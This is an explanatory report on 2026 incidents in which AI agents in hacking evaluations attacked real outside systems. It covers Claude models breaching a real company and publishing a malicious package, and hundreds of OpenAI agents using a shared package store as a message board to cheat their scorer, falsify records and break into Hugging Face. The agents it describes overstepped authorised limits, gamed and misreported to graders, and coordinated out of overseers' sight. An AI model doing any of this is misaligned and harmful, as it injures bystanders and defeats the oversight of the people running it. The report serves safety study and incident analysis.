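# AI agents that keep going despite signs of harm to outside systems, and how to detect and stop them

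## What does it mean for an agent to persist despite signs of harm?

In 2026, the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company in a security exercise when it found the website of a real company with almost the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the site was real, then broke in, downloaded user records and deleted a user's account. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first account of the case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

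Researchers use "persistence" to mean an AI agent's tendency to keep working until its task is complete. It becomes a safety problem when the agent keeps working despite evidence that it is damaging or breaking into someone else's systems. Several developers disclosed such cases in 2026, mostly from tests of hacking ability in which agents reached real organisations' systems.

### How an agent works

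An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies instructions, passes the model's commands to tools such as a command line or a web browser, and returns the results as new text. The model writes some reasoning (its chain of thought) and issues the next command, and the loop repeats until the agent submits an answer, gives up through whatever exit the harness offers, or reaches its limit on time or text. One such attempt at a task is a run, and the full record of a run is its transcript. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, with no human messages along the way, according to the fuller assessment the company published in September 2026.

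Developers usually place an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain its actions. The sandbox is distinct from the agent's scope, which is the set of systems and actions that the people in charge have authorised for the task. An agent can often reach things outside its scope. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents compete, relies on this distinction. It argues that operators of real systems cannot tailor technical permissions to each task, so careful configuration alone will not restrict agents to what they are authorised to do.

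Many of the known cases come from capture-the-flag tasks, which developers use to measure how well a model can hack. The agent receives a fictional scenario and a target machine, and has to break in, in any way it chooses, and retrieve a hidden string called the flag. Since the agent is supposed to attack, the difference between the exercise and a real intrusion is whose machine it attacks. Anthropic's exercises lacked both a technical and a written boundary. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the access open, and the instructions didn't list which systems were in scope.

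Models learn to act as agents largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often a simple program) scores each result, and the training algorithm makes the actions behind high scores more likely. If the grader awards 1 for the correct flag and 0 for anything else, the score doesn't reflect harm to bystanders. An agent that stops and reports a broken exercise gets 0, just like one that fails. An agent that finds the flag by an unauthorised route once in a hundred attempts averages 0.01, so the algorithm makes that route more likely. Developers can penalise the unauthorised route or score a well-judged stop as a success, but they have to do so deliberately. OpenAI reports in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that rewards in training had reinforced out-of-bounds behaviour in the model that drove an attack on Hugging Face,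 a platform for sharing AI models and data.

### Four questions about a run

A signal of harm is evidence, available to the agent, that its actions affect a real system outside its scope. When an agent has done damage, we can locate the fault by asking four questions in order.

| Question | Fault if the answer is no | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Was a signal of harm available to the agent? | Blindness | Put the evidence in the agent's path; require a check of ownership before it acts |
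| Did the agent notice it? | Misreading | Name the systems in scope; train the model to recognise live systems |
| Did it conclude that the harm was real? | Rationalisation | A judge outside the run; a rule that applies under doubt |
| Did it stop? | Knowing continuation | Change what training rewards; halt the agent from outside |

All four use the same invented example. A retailer asks an agent to test the security of its staging server, a private copy of its website where engineers try out changes before customers see them. The retailer tells the agent that the customer data on the server is made up, but an engineer has mistakenly connected the server to the live customer database. The agent gets in, lists the customer table and retrieves names, addresses and orders, the newest placed forty seconds earlier. It plans next to change one customer's password to prove that an attacker could.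 The customers are third parties, meaning they do not run the agent and never agreed to take part in a test.

Suppose the harness shortens long outputs and cuts the timestamp column, so the agent never reads the evidence. General lessons about respecting live data will not help here, but a routine check of which database the server uses would. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, measured how rarely agents look for evidence they have not been shown. When the decisive fact was in an email that the agent would have to go out of its way to open, agents opened it in 0% of runs in one setting and 6% in another, and they carried out the harmful action in 98.7% and 92.7% of runs, respectively. Agents opened the email in nine runs and stopped in eight of them.

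Even if the timestamps reach the agent, it may misread them as the time when someone loaded the test data, and continue. A more precise instruction could be enough to prevent this, for example one that names the staging database and gives the date of its newest record. Anthropic judged it likely that its model would not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope.

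Rationalisation looks different from misreading in the transcript. The agent writes that orders placed forty seconds ago look like they came from real customers. Then it returns to the instructions, which called the data made up, decides that a script must be generating orders to make the exercise realistic, and changes the password. To tell rationalisation from misreading in practice, one can show the same output to a fresh copy of the model that has no task to finish. If the fresh copy calls the data live, the evidence was clear enough, and something in the run distorted how the agent interpreted it. Anthropic made this comparison after Claude Mythos 5 had reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and fresh copies were much more likely to call the same material real. More evidence does little to correct rationalisation, because the agent can fit each new sign into its existing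 explanation.

An agent can sometimes reasonably argue that its target is simulated. Designers of security exercises deliberately include realistic details, and Anthropic pointed out in July that a realistic-looking target is not by itself proof that the target is real. But concluding that the target is probably simulated is not enough to justify going ahead. Let *p* be the probability that the data is live, *V* the value of the step if it is not, and *H* the harm if it is. Going ahead is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *pH*, that is, if *p* is below *V*/(*V* + *H*). If tampering with a real customer's account is 99 times as bad as the proof is useful, the agent should hold back once the probability reaches 1%.

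Knowing continuation, in which an agent has the relevant information and understands the harm but proceeds anyway, is the clearest fault and in some ways the hardest to fix. For example, the agent writes that these are real customers who have nothing to do with the test, then changes the password because its report needs the proof. *SEAM* found in its experiments that agents commonly reached the page with the decisive fact and recognised the harm, but did not reliably act on that recognition. The same agents refused when someone stated the harm to them in words.

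An agent that passes all four questions drops the password step, leaves the database alone, and tells the retailer what it found and what it has already accessed or changed. It doesn't have to end the whole run, because it can keep testing any parts of the staging server that match the description in its instructions.

To conclude that the harm is real, an agent must judge both that the system is real and that it is out of scope. Opus 4.7 judged correctly that the website was real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the site was reachable and the name matched. When Anthropic later replayed that run, further proof that the business was real did not change the model's behaviour, while a notice forbidding access mostly kept it away. A developer who had classified the case as "did not know it was real" would therefore have chosen the wrong remedy.

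Some of the four questions can also be answered more firmly than others. Server logs and transcripts show which evidence reached the agent and whether it stopped. What it noticed and concluded must be inferred, usually from the chain of thought, and a model does not write down everything that shapes its next action. ("Notice" and "conclude" are shorthand for what a transcript and further tests reveal, and imply nothing about experience.) Anthropic ran into this difficulty in July, when it took the models' statements about a simulation largely at face value and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its fit with what its developers intend. In September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about belief, and that the reasoning had leaned towards the conclusion that let the task continue.

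### Misuse, accidents and resistance to shutdown

In misuse, a person wants the harm and uses the agent to cause it. OpenAI expects attackers to direct groups of agents at chosen organisations in this way. When an agent persists despite signs of harm, nobody has asked for the harm. Capture-the-flag exercises make this distinction a little less clear, because the agent really was told to attack but attacks the wrong target. Misuse and persistence still need different defences. Screening out malicious users would not stop the retailer's agent, because the retailer is an honest customer with a lawful request.

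An accident that gives no warning is different from persisting despite signs of harm. If the agent's first harmless-looking command had crashed the live database, with no earlier sign that the database was live, the fault would lie with whoever connected the two systems. The agent's conduct would come into question only with its next command. One run at Anthropic included both an accident and the agent's conduct after it. During an exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target machine a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. The model kept working for hours and broke into a third party's machine while describing it as part of the exercise. The four questions apply to what the model did after the accident.

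The same run shows that persistence differs from resisting shutdown, where an agent acts to prevent people from halting it. When the model found its target gone, it tried to abort the task, but an error in the harness made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and persisted partly because it had no working way to stop. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents. The distinction is less clear in OpenAI's material, because OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automatic graders, though it saw little sign that they tried to thwart human reviewers. An agent can harm a third party for hours and still obey the first order to stop, so evidence of persistence does not show how it would respond to that order.

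### Why developers want persistence

An agent that gave up at every obstacle would be of little use. Software work consists largely of obstacles, such as packages that will not install, tests that fail for no obvious reason, and missing documents. If each step of a task has a 2% chance of hitting an obstacle, an agent that quits at the first one will finish a 100-step task about 13% of the time (0.98^100). OpenAI calls persistent work over long periods crucial for solving complex tasks. In the same investigation, it found that its models rarely gave up and often turned to more out-of-bounds methods as time went on.

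An obstacle and a boundary can look alike to an agent during a run. A refused connection may come from a faulty setting that the user would want fixed, or it may mark the limit of what the user is authorized to access. Training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles will also encourage it to get past boundaries, unless the tasks reward it for telling the two apart.

In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents long operations tasks that no agent could solve without breaking a documented constraint, and compared their behaviour with and without persistence. Across four models, persistence raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the simulated user kept silent, agreed, or delegated the work with expressions of trust. It fell to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action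 before allowing the next, which takes up the attention that people hope to save by giving long tasks to an agent. These figures don't estimate how often agents do harm in ordinary work, because the tasks had no clean solution and breaking a documented constraint does not always injure a third party.

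## What did Claude models do when their test targets turned out to be real?

In three of the four incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the agent turned to outside systems after failing against its assigned target or losing contact with it. On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents, which involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model. On 9 September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth, from January, and re-examined the first three in far more detail.

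Irregular, an outside firm, built the exercises for all seven runs behind these incidents. Anthropic called them simulations in its prompts, but the internet connection was real. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, because the company wanted to measure their full ability. In July, Anthropic listed real-time monitoring among the measures that would have exposed the problem sooner. Once an attack had begun, little could end it besides the agent's own judgement, its time limit or a dead connection.

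To find out why the models carried on, Anthropic's researchers replayed the runs. They restarted a model from a chosen point, sometimes after editing what it had just read, and counted how often it acted the same way. They also paused transcripts to ask the model questions. Both methods have weaknesses, because the wording of a question changed the answers, other models graded most of the results, and a replay often starts from a transcript already full of the behaviour under study. Comparisons between two versions of the same replay are therefore more trustworthy than the rate from any single version.

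### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Opus 4.7 had to find a flag, which was the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with nearly the same name. Within about a hundred actions, it had downloaded every user's email address, read private data and deleted an account. It counted 433 users, described them in its reasoning as real, and then considered which of their names was the flag. The attack ended only when the real company's server stopped responding.

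The model attacked the same company in three other runs of the exercise. According to Anthropic, it eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

The model usually recognised that the company was real but misjudged what it was authorised to do. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether the company was a real, operating business, it answered yes 89% of the time. When they asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time. But when they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded in every sample that it had no permission. In replays of the key moments, its own reasoning raised ownership or authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

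The model's estimates were enough to justify stopping. When asked what the system was, it gave on average a 47% chance that the organisers had an arrangement with a real company, a 27% chance that they had built the site for the exercise, and a 25% chance that the company had nothing to do with it. Under the rule for weighing a step's value against its harm, a 25% chance of hitting a bystander means the step is justified only if its value is more than a third of the harm it would do. A step towards a flag seems unlikely to meet that threshold if the harm is deleting a stranger's account.

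Replays confirmed that scope was the weak point. In replays that began at the moment of discovery, the unedited model acted against the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old left the figure at about 67%. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading data rather than changing it. A firm note from the operator cut the figure to zero.

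### Mythos 5 and the public package

Mythos 5's exercise involved another fictional company. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software, and wait for the company's systems to install it. Anthropic thinks it plausible, but is not sure, that the exercise's makers intended this route. However, the model had access to the real PyPI.

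Early on, at its 81st action, the model wrote that the registry's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it reasoned that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded that it was probably in a simulation after all. According to Anthropic's July account, two of its reasons were that it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, and that it took the date, 2026, as proof of staging. The certificates and the date were both genuine.

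The model took more than a thousand further actions to get an account, including failed attempts to obtain money for a phone number. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. After it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter the firm's live database. The model interpreted the scanners as scripted characters in the exercise. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour (Anthropic first reported 90 minutes in September, then corrected the figure). The model never stopped by choice. It was preparing another malicious package when the run reached its time limit.

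Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool output from the run in isolation, judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, the model clearly labelled about 1% as real. It attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address the question for the remaining 27%.

The model's answers to the researchers' questions also changed over the run. Just after it committed itself to the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. What the model said it believed also depended partly on the text in its context. The harness compressed the transcript twice to save space, and the figure dropped after one compression and jumped to about 40% after the other.

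Evidence of harm changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. In replays starting just before it committed to the plan, adding signs of a real network raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. With or without those signs, it took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

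In one paused transcript, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researcher asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%, or less. An agent weighing the risk should let its estimate guide what it does, but Mythos 5 more often changed the estimate to fit what it was already doing. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it went back to being certain that it was in a simulation in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

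This is rationalisation, but it is hard to rule out that the model continued knowingly, especially around the time it committed to acting, when it often acknowledged possible real effects. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that operators would not read the answer (27% against 13%). Researchers then used a tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model had called its environment simulated, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

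Reminding the model of the rules helped, but the effect faded within a few turns. When researchers inserted a message restricting the model to the systems named in its task, it stopped in 90% of replays if the message was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction further back. It saw the same pattern with Opus 4.7 and the test model.

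### Anthropic's test model and the replica of the internet

Anthropic's test model, which the company considers about as capable as Mythos 5, was working on its exercise as intended when the evaluation software automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. While looking for the missing machine, the model reached the public internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it ran experiments to find out whether the internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One security certificate exactly matched the published version, but a well-known public file store was missing, and some replies arrived faster than the model thought a real connection would allow. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

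That hypothesis is far-fetched, and the model was lenient in judging the evidence for it. During the run, it counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real network, while a fresh copy that judged them one at a time counted 66%. When researchers replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When asked afterwards whether it had been biased, it admitted at least some bias in every sample. Mythos 5 was much less willing to admit bias.

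After concluding that it was dealing with a replica, the model looked for its flag elsewhere. Anthropic reported in July that the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. It decided that nearby machines belonged to other competitors in the exercise and tried to enter several. It got into one, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. About 600 actions after its conclusion about the replica, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

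The replays make this outcome look more like luck, although in July it seemed to be the good one of the three. Researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945^12 ≈ 0.49). If its decisions depended heavily on one another, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which description is closer.

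The model had trouble with the third question rather than the fourth. It backed off in every replay when researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the company was real, and never backed off when the inserted sentence stated that the internet was simulated. It could act on the right conclusion but seldom reached it unaided. Its stated principles also did little to stop it. Asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 responses. In 210 of those 225, it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

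### The early Opus 4.6 that could not abort

In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own target and could not abort. It then found a third party's machine and used a password stored there to gain full control of it. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. It stopped when it had used up its text budget.

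Unlike Mythos 5 and the test model, this model never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated what it found as part of the exercise, and described the attacks that way in 87% of its reasoning passages. In about 1%, it mentioned that an unrelated third party might be involved. In one of these, it wrote that the machines were probably not part of its challenge, but a few actions later it was considering how to log in to another such machine. It never questioned its authorisation, and when researchers asked about this later, it claimed every time that it had been authorised.

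The model noticed a sign of harm and then stopped considering it, without arguing at length as Mythos 5 did. That is closer to misreading than to rationalisation, although Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of this run. The company is less concerned about this run than about the other three, largely because the model tried so often to leave.

A replay of the test model's run gives some idea of how much a working exit would have helped. Researchers changed the model's instructions to offer a command that would end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and the model gave a valid reason. The model abandoned the task within four turns in every replay that started where it found its target gone. It did so within ten turns in only 40% of replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real. The exit worked best before the model had put effort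 into an alternative. A broken exit does not account for everything that happened in January, because an agent that cannot end its task can still avoid interfering with other people's machines.

### Do newer models behave better?

In July Anthropic observed that only the newest of the three models involved had stopped without prompting, which it said was consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately. It also warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence of such a trend.

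Each model faced a different exercise, so nobody can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the situation. Opus 4.7 found a company whose name matched its target, which gave it a reason to think the company was in scope. The test model found a company with no such link. The incidents don't show what either model would have done in the other's place. There were also very few runs. At 95% confidence, one stop in one run is compatible with a true stopping rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, and no stops in four runs is compatible with any rate up to about 60%. The fourth incident makes any ordering by model age even less clear, since the oldest model tried eight times to quit.

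Replays compare models more fairly because they put each one at the same point in the same transcript. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which each model did not go ahead on its next turn. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are newer than the models in the incidents.

| Point in the transcript | Model from the original run | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 commits to publishing the package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
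| Test model turns to neighbouring machines | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | just under 50% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 held back fairly consistently, while Opus 5 ranged from always holding back to almost never doing so. At the point where the test model turned to neighbouring machines, the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back in about 85% of replays, more often than any newer model. Each replay tested only a single turn, which shows little about how a model would have behaved over a thousand turns of its own.

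Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, still more often than the older Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). The software running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly called the situation fake in some way.

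Later models did much better in Siren, a test in which Anthropic deliberately left weaknesses in a sandbox. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four most recent models misused what they found outside the sandbox in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. They also said they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the researchers could not tell whether they were careful because of their training or because they suspected a test. Such suspicion may restrain a model in Siren, but in the package incident Mythos 5 justified continuing by its belief that it was in a simulation.

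### Operational failure or misalignment?

Anthropic had reasons for its July view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure. The company had given its models false information about the internet and ordered them to attack something, without specifying the limits of the exercise. Its models used an open path, whereas OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw to escape their sandbox before attacking Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also pursued no goal except the flag, and the safeguards on its released products would have blocked the attacks.

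Several outside commentators also blamed people. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that many in the field would see the lapse as "sloppy". He pointed out that security firms routinely test dangerous tools in isolated environments, and that others expect them to make sure the isolation works. In ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*, Jake Moore of the security company ESET spoke of a "clear design fault". Even after the September assessment, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treated the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, because one firm had built all the exercises.

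By September, Anthropic saw two forms of misalignment in the transcripts. It called them biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which a model is willing to pursue the task even when that could do harm. The experiments on Mythos 5 had undercut the July account, which relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

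Anthropic also found fault with its own preparation. Its checks before release had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. While training Mythos 5, the company made two versions and trained only one of them on early exercises that rewarded accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other, which its staff found much more usable. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving those exercises out was a mistake, and thinks the omission probably contributed to the model's conduct.

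Anthropic still holds to its operational explanation, believing that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. But it no longer holds that a model's stated belief that it is in a simulation largely excuses what it did. The replays support both parts of this position. Giving the same model a clear statement of scope or a working exit often prevented the attack, and a different model given the same transcript often declined to continue.

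How much the test setup explains differs from case to case. A missing list of permitted systems explains much of what Opus 4.7 did, and a broken exit explains some of what the early Opus 4.6 did. Mythos 5 is the hardest to excuse, because it explicitly identified the possible harm and then took more than a thousand actions towards it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. A configuration error cannot explain that case, because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

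### METR's independent review

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the models. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check that run, but in July it withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. Anthropic turned to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. Under their agreement, The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports, METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. The first term runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

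If the eight weeks began with the announcement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November, but a search found no published METR findings on the incidents. METR has since published other work on Anthropic, which is easy to confuse with this investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's own August report. Anthropic had a right of veto over that review but redacted nothing. On 5 November METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that study, on the grounds that it could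 help other developers advance faster. So even if METR has wide access, the public may not be able to check its conclusions about the four incidents.

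## Why did hundreds of OpenAI agents join an attack on Hugging Face?

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026, and their transcripts suggest they usually knew the attack was outside their task. The Claude agents, by contrast, had mostly decided that their targets were simulated or part of the exercise. Most of the OpenAI agents were stuck on tasks they could not complete by permitted means, and they hoped to find something on Hugging Face's servers that would help them fool the program scoring their work. At least one wrote that it should carry on because other agents were doing the same.

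Most public knowledge of the agents' reasoning comes from one investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 of free access to its models and could remove non-public information from their report.

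### The test and the package store

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent receives an input that triggers a flaw in a program, and must use that flaw to break into a copy of the program running elsewhere and retrieve the flag. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other route would fail. Some flaws are too slight to support an attack, and the benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited as intended.

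On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Like Anthropic, it switched off, for these agents, the filters that block hacking in its released products. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that those products use.

Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to communicate. But the sandboxes fetched software packages from a shared internal store, where agents could leave text for others to read. Agents in training had been doing this since May, when an agent missing a file left a note reading "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In late June, agents gained control of the store, and in early July their heavy use knocked it offline. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the notes. However, OpenAI reports that it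 had trained the internal research model while agents were using the old store as a message board, and thinks this probably made the model more readily think of creating a new one.

### A message board for cheating

On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the target program threw away the output of the flawed step. It noticed that other agents were using the same store and posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

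The agents soon worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so any of them could produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting it would have earned a full score, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. They spent the following days trying to get around the check they expected.

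A second agent, with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, took over the founder's notes and began handing out work. It sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents worked on replacing their target programs with easier ones, interfering with the scorer and falsifying their own records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, and all the falsifications were small and obvious tests. They saw no sign that the agents had found a general way past the scorer by 13 July.

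Some experiments required an agent to risk or end its own run. Coordinators often had other agents recruit those with little budget left. Recruiters sometimes pressed reluctant agents, and told one that the results would save hundreds of others. An agent with a very large budget worried about forfeiting its own chance, then agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed the scorer would fail it anyway because it had already seen the flag.

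Volunteers like this one thought they had little to lose, so their cooperation was less selfless than it first appears. But agents also shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

The agents also developed rules that let them claim a job and put a hold on an action or veto it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically. The rules worked unevenly. One agent proposed a high-stakes step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

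### From the board to a real company

On 9 July, the board's founder found a restricted Hugging Face dataset of another model's transcripts from a similar hacking test, and asked whether anyone had credentials. The next day, another agent found some that users had exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14. The agents made little progress for the rest of that day. They requested access to private datasets and got it in a few cases, but Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots.

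Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials got a Hugging Face server to return private files. About 20% of the agents on the board were then taking part in the attack, and within hours more than 90% were. By 16:00 UTC, an agent was running its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and roughly 60% of the board's traffic was about the attack.

According to OpenAI, agents went on to run code on 41 production servers, download four private code repositories and gain administrator-level access to a cluster of machines. They got from a single server to several clusters in less than 13 hours. They also broke into a sandbox run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal and launched parts of the attack from there.

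Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. All eleven agents the analysis had ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the runs, but do not know what it was. On 13 July, Hugging Face blocked the remaining agents. Some noticed only that their access had stopped working, and one of these assumed the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

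### Who took part

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly. The roughly 500 agents that never joined did not necessarily refuse, since some of their runs had ended before the attack began.

These rates describe agents that were already cheating together. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so if the total was at least 20,000, at most 6% of them used the board. An agent picked at random from the test was unlikely to attack Hugging Face, but an agent that had found the board and was still running on 11 July was very likely to join the attack.

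According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests covered several models, but the company has identified only two in the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the internal research model powered about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI says this model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and was trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and OpenAI never planned to release it. Agents running this model built the main chain of steps from the exposed credentials into Hugging Face's servers.

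GPT-5.6 Sol powered the other 5% or so. One Sol agent confirmed that exposed credentials worked and created a repository on Hugging Face. Another repeated a break-in that the internal research model had carried out first, ran code on a different server and tried to go further, but the server's permissions stopped it. Others copied rows from private datasets. Sol's contributions were smaller, but they show that a released model would also join the attack, at least without the safeguards that customers' agents have.

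Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI collected by searching for use of the board. That is about 10%, roughly twice Sol's share of the attack. Sol agents might have been less willing to attack once they had found the board, but the difference might equally reflect when their runs happened to start and end. How likely each model was to misbehave can't be worked out from these shares without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched with each model, and the company withheld some figures about the size of the experiments.

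### What the agents hoped to gain

To study motives, the investigators examined the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 8:00 to 9:00 UTC on 11 July. They had AI agents read their transcripts and tag every motive that appeared in the reasoning, so one agent could receive several tags.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code, or access to it | 97 |
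| A solution to the task, or transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues say they did not have time to inspect these tags in detail. Small differences between the rows mean little, and the low figure for helping peers may only reflect how the tagging agents defined their categories.

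Few of the agents had a definite plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and then became a leading coordinator, reasoned that it might find earlier agents' hidden logs for its exact task, and that even logs of failed attempts could contain something new. The agent that handed out much of the work on the board had a more ambitious idea, which was to swap in the agents' easier versions of the ExploitGym targets if Hugging Face's machines were serving them. Its helpers found no evidence that they were, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

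OpenAI reported that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and attacked Hugging Face to find or steal solutions. Early press coverage agreed; Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said the models broke in "to steal the answers to a benchmark". Wijk and colleagues conclude instead that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. Their tagging agents labeled this the primary motive in about 60% of cases, and getting solutions or other agents' transcripts in roughly 30%.

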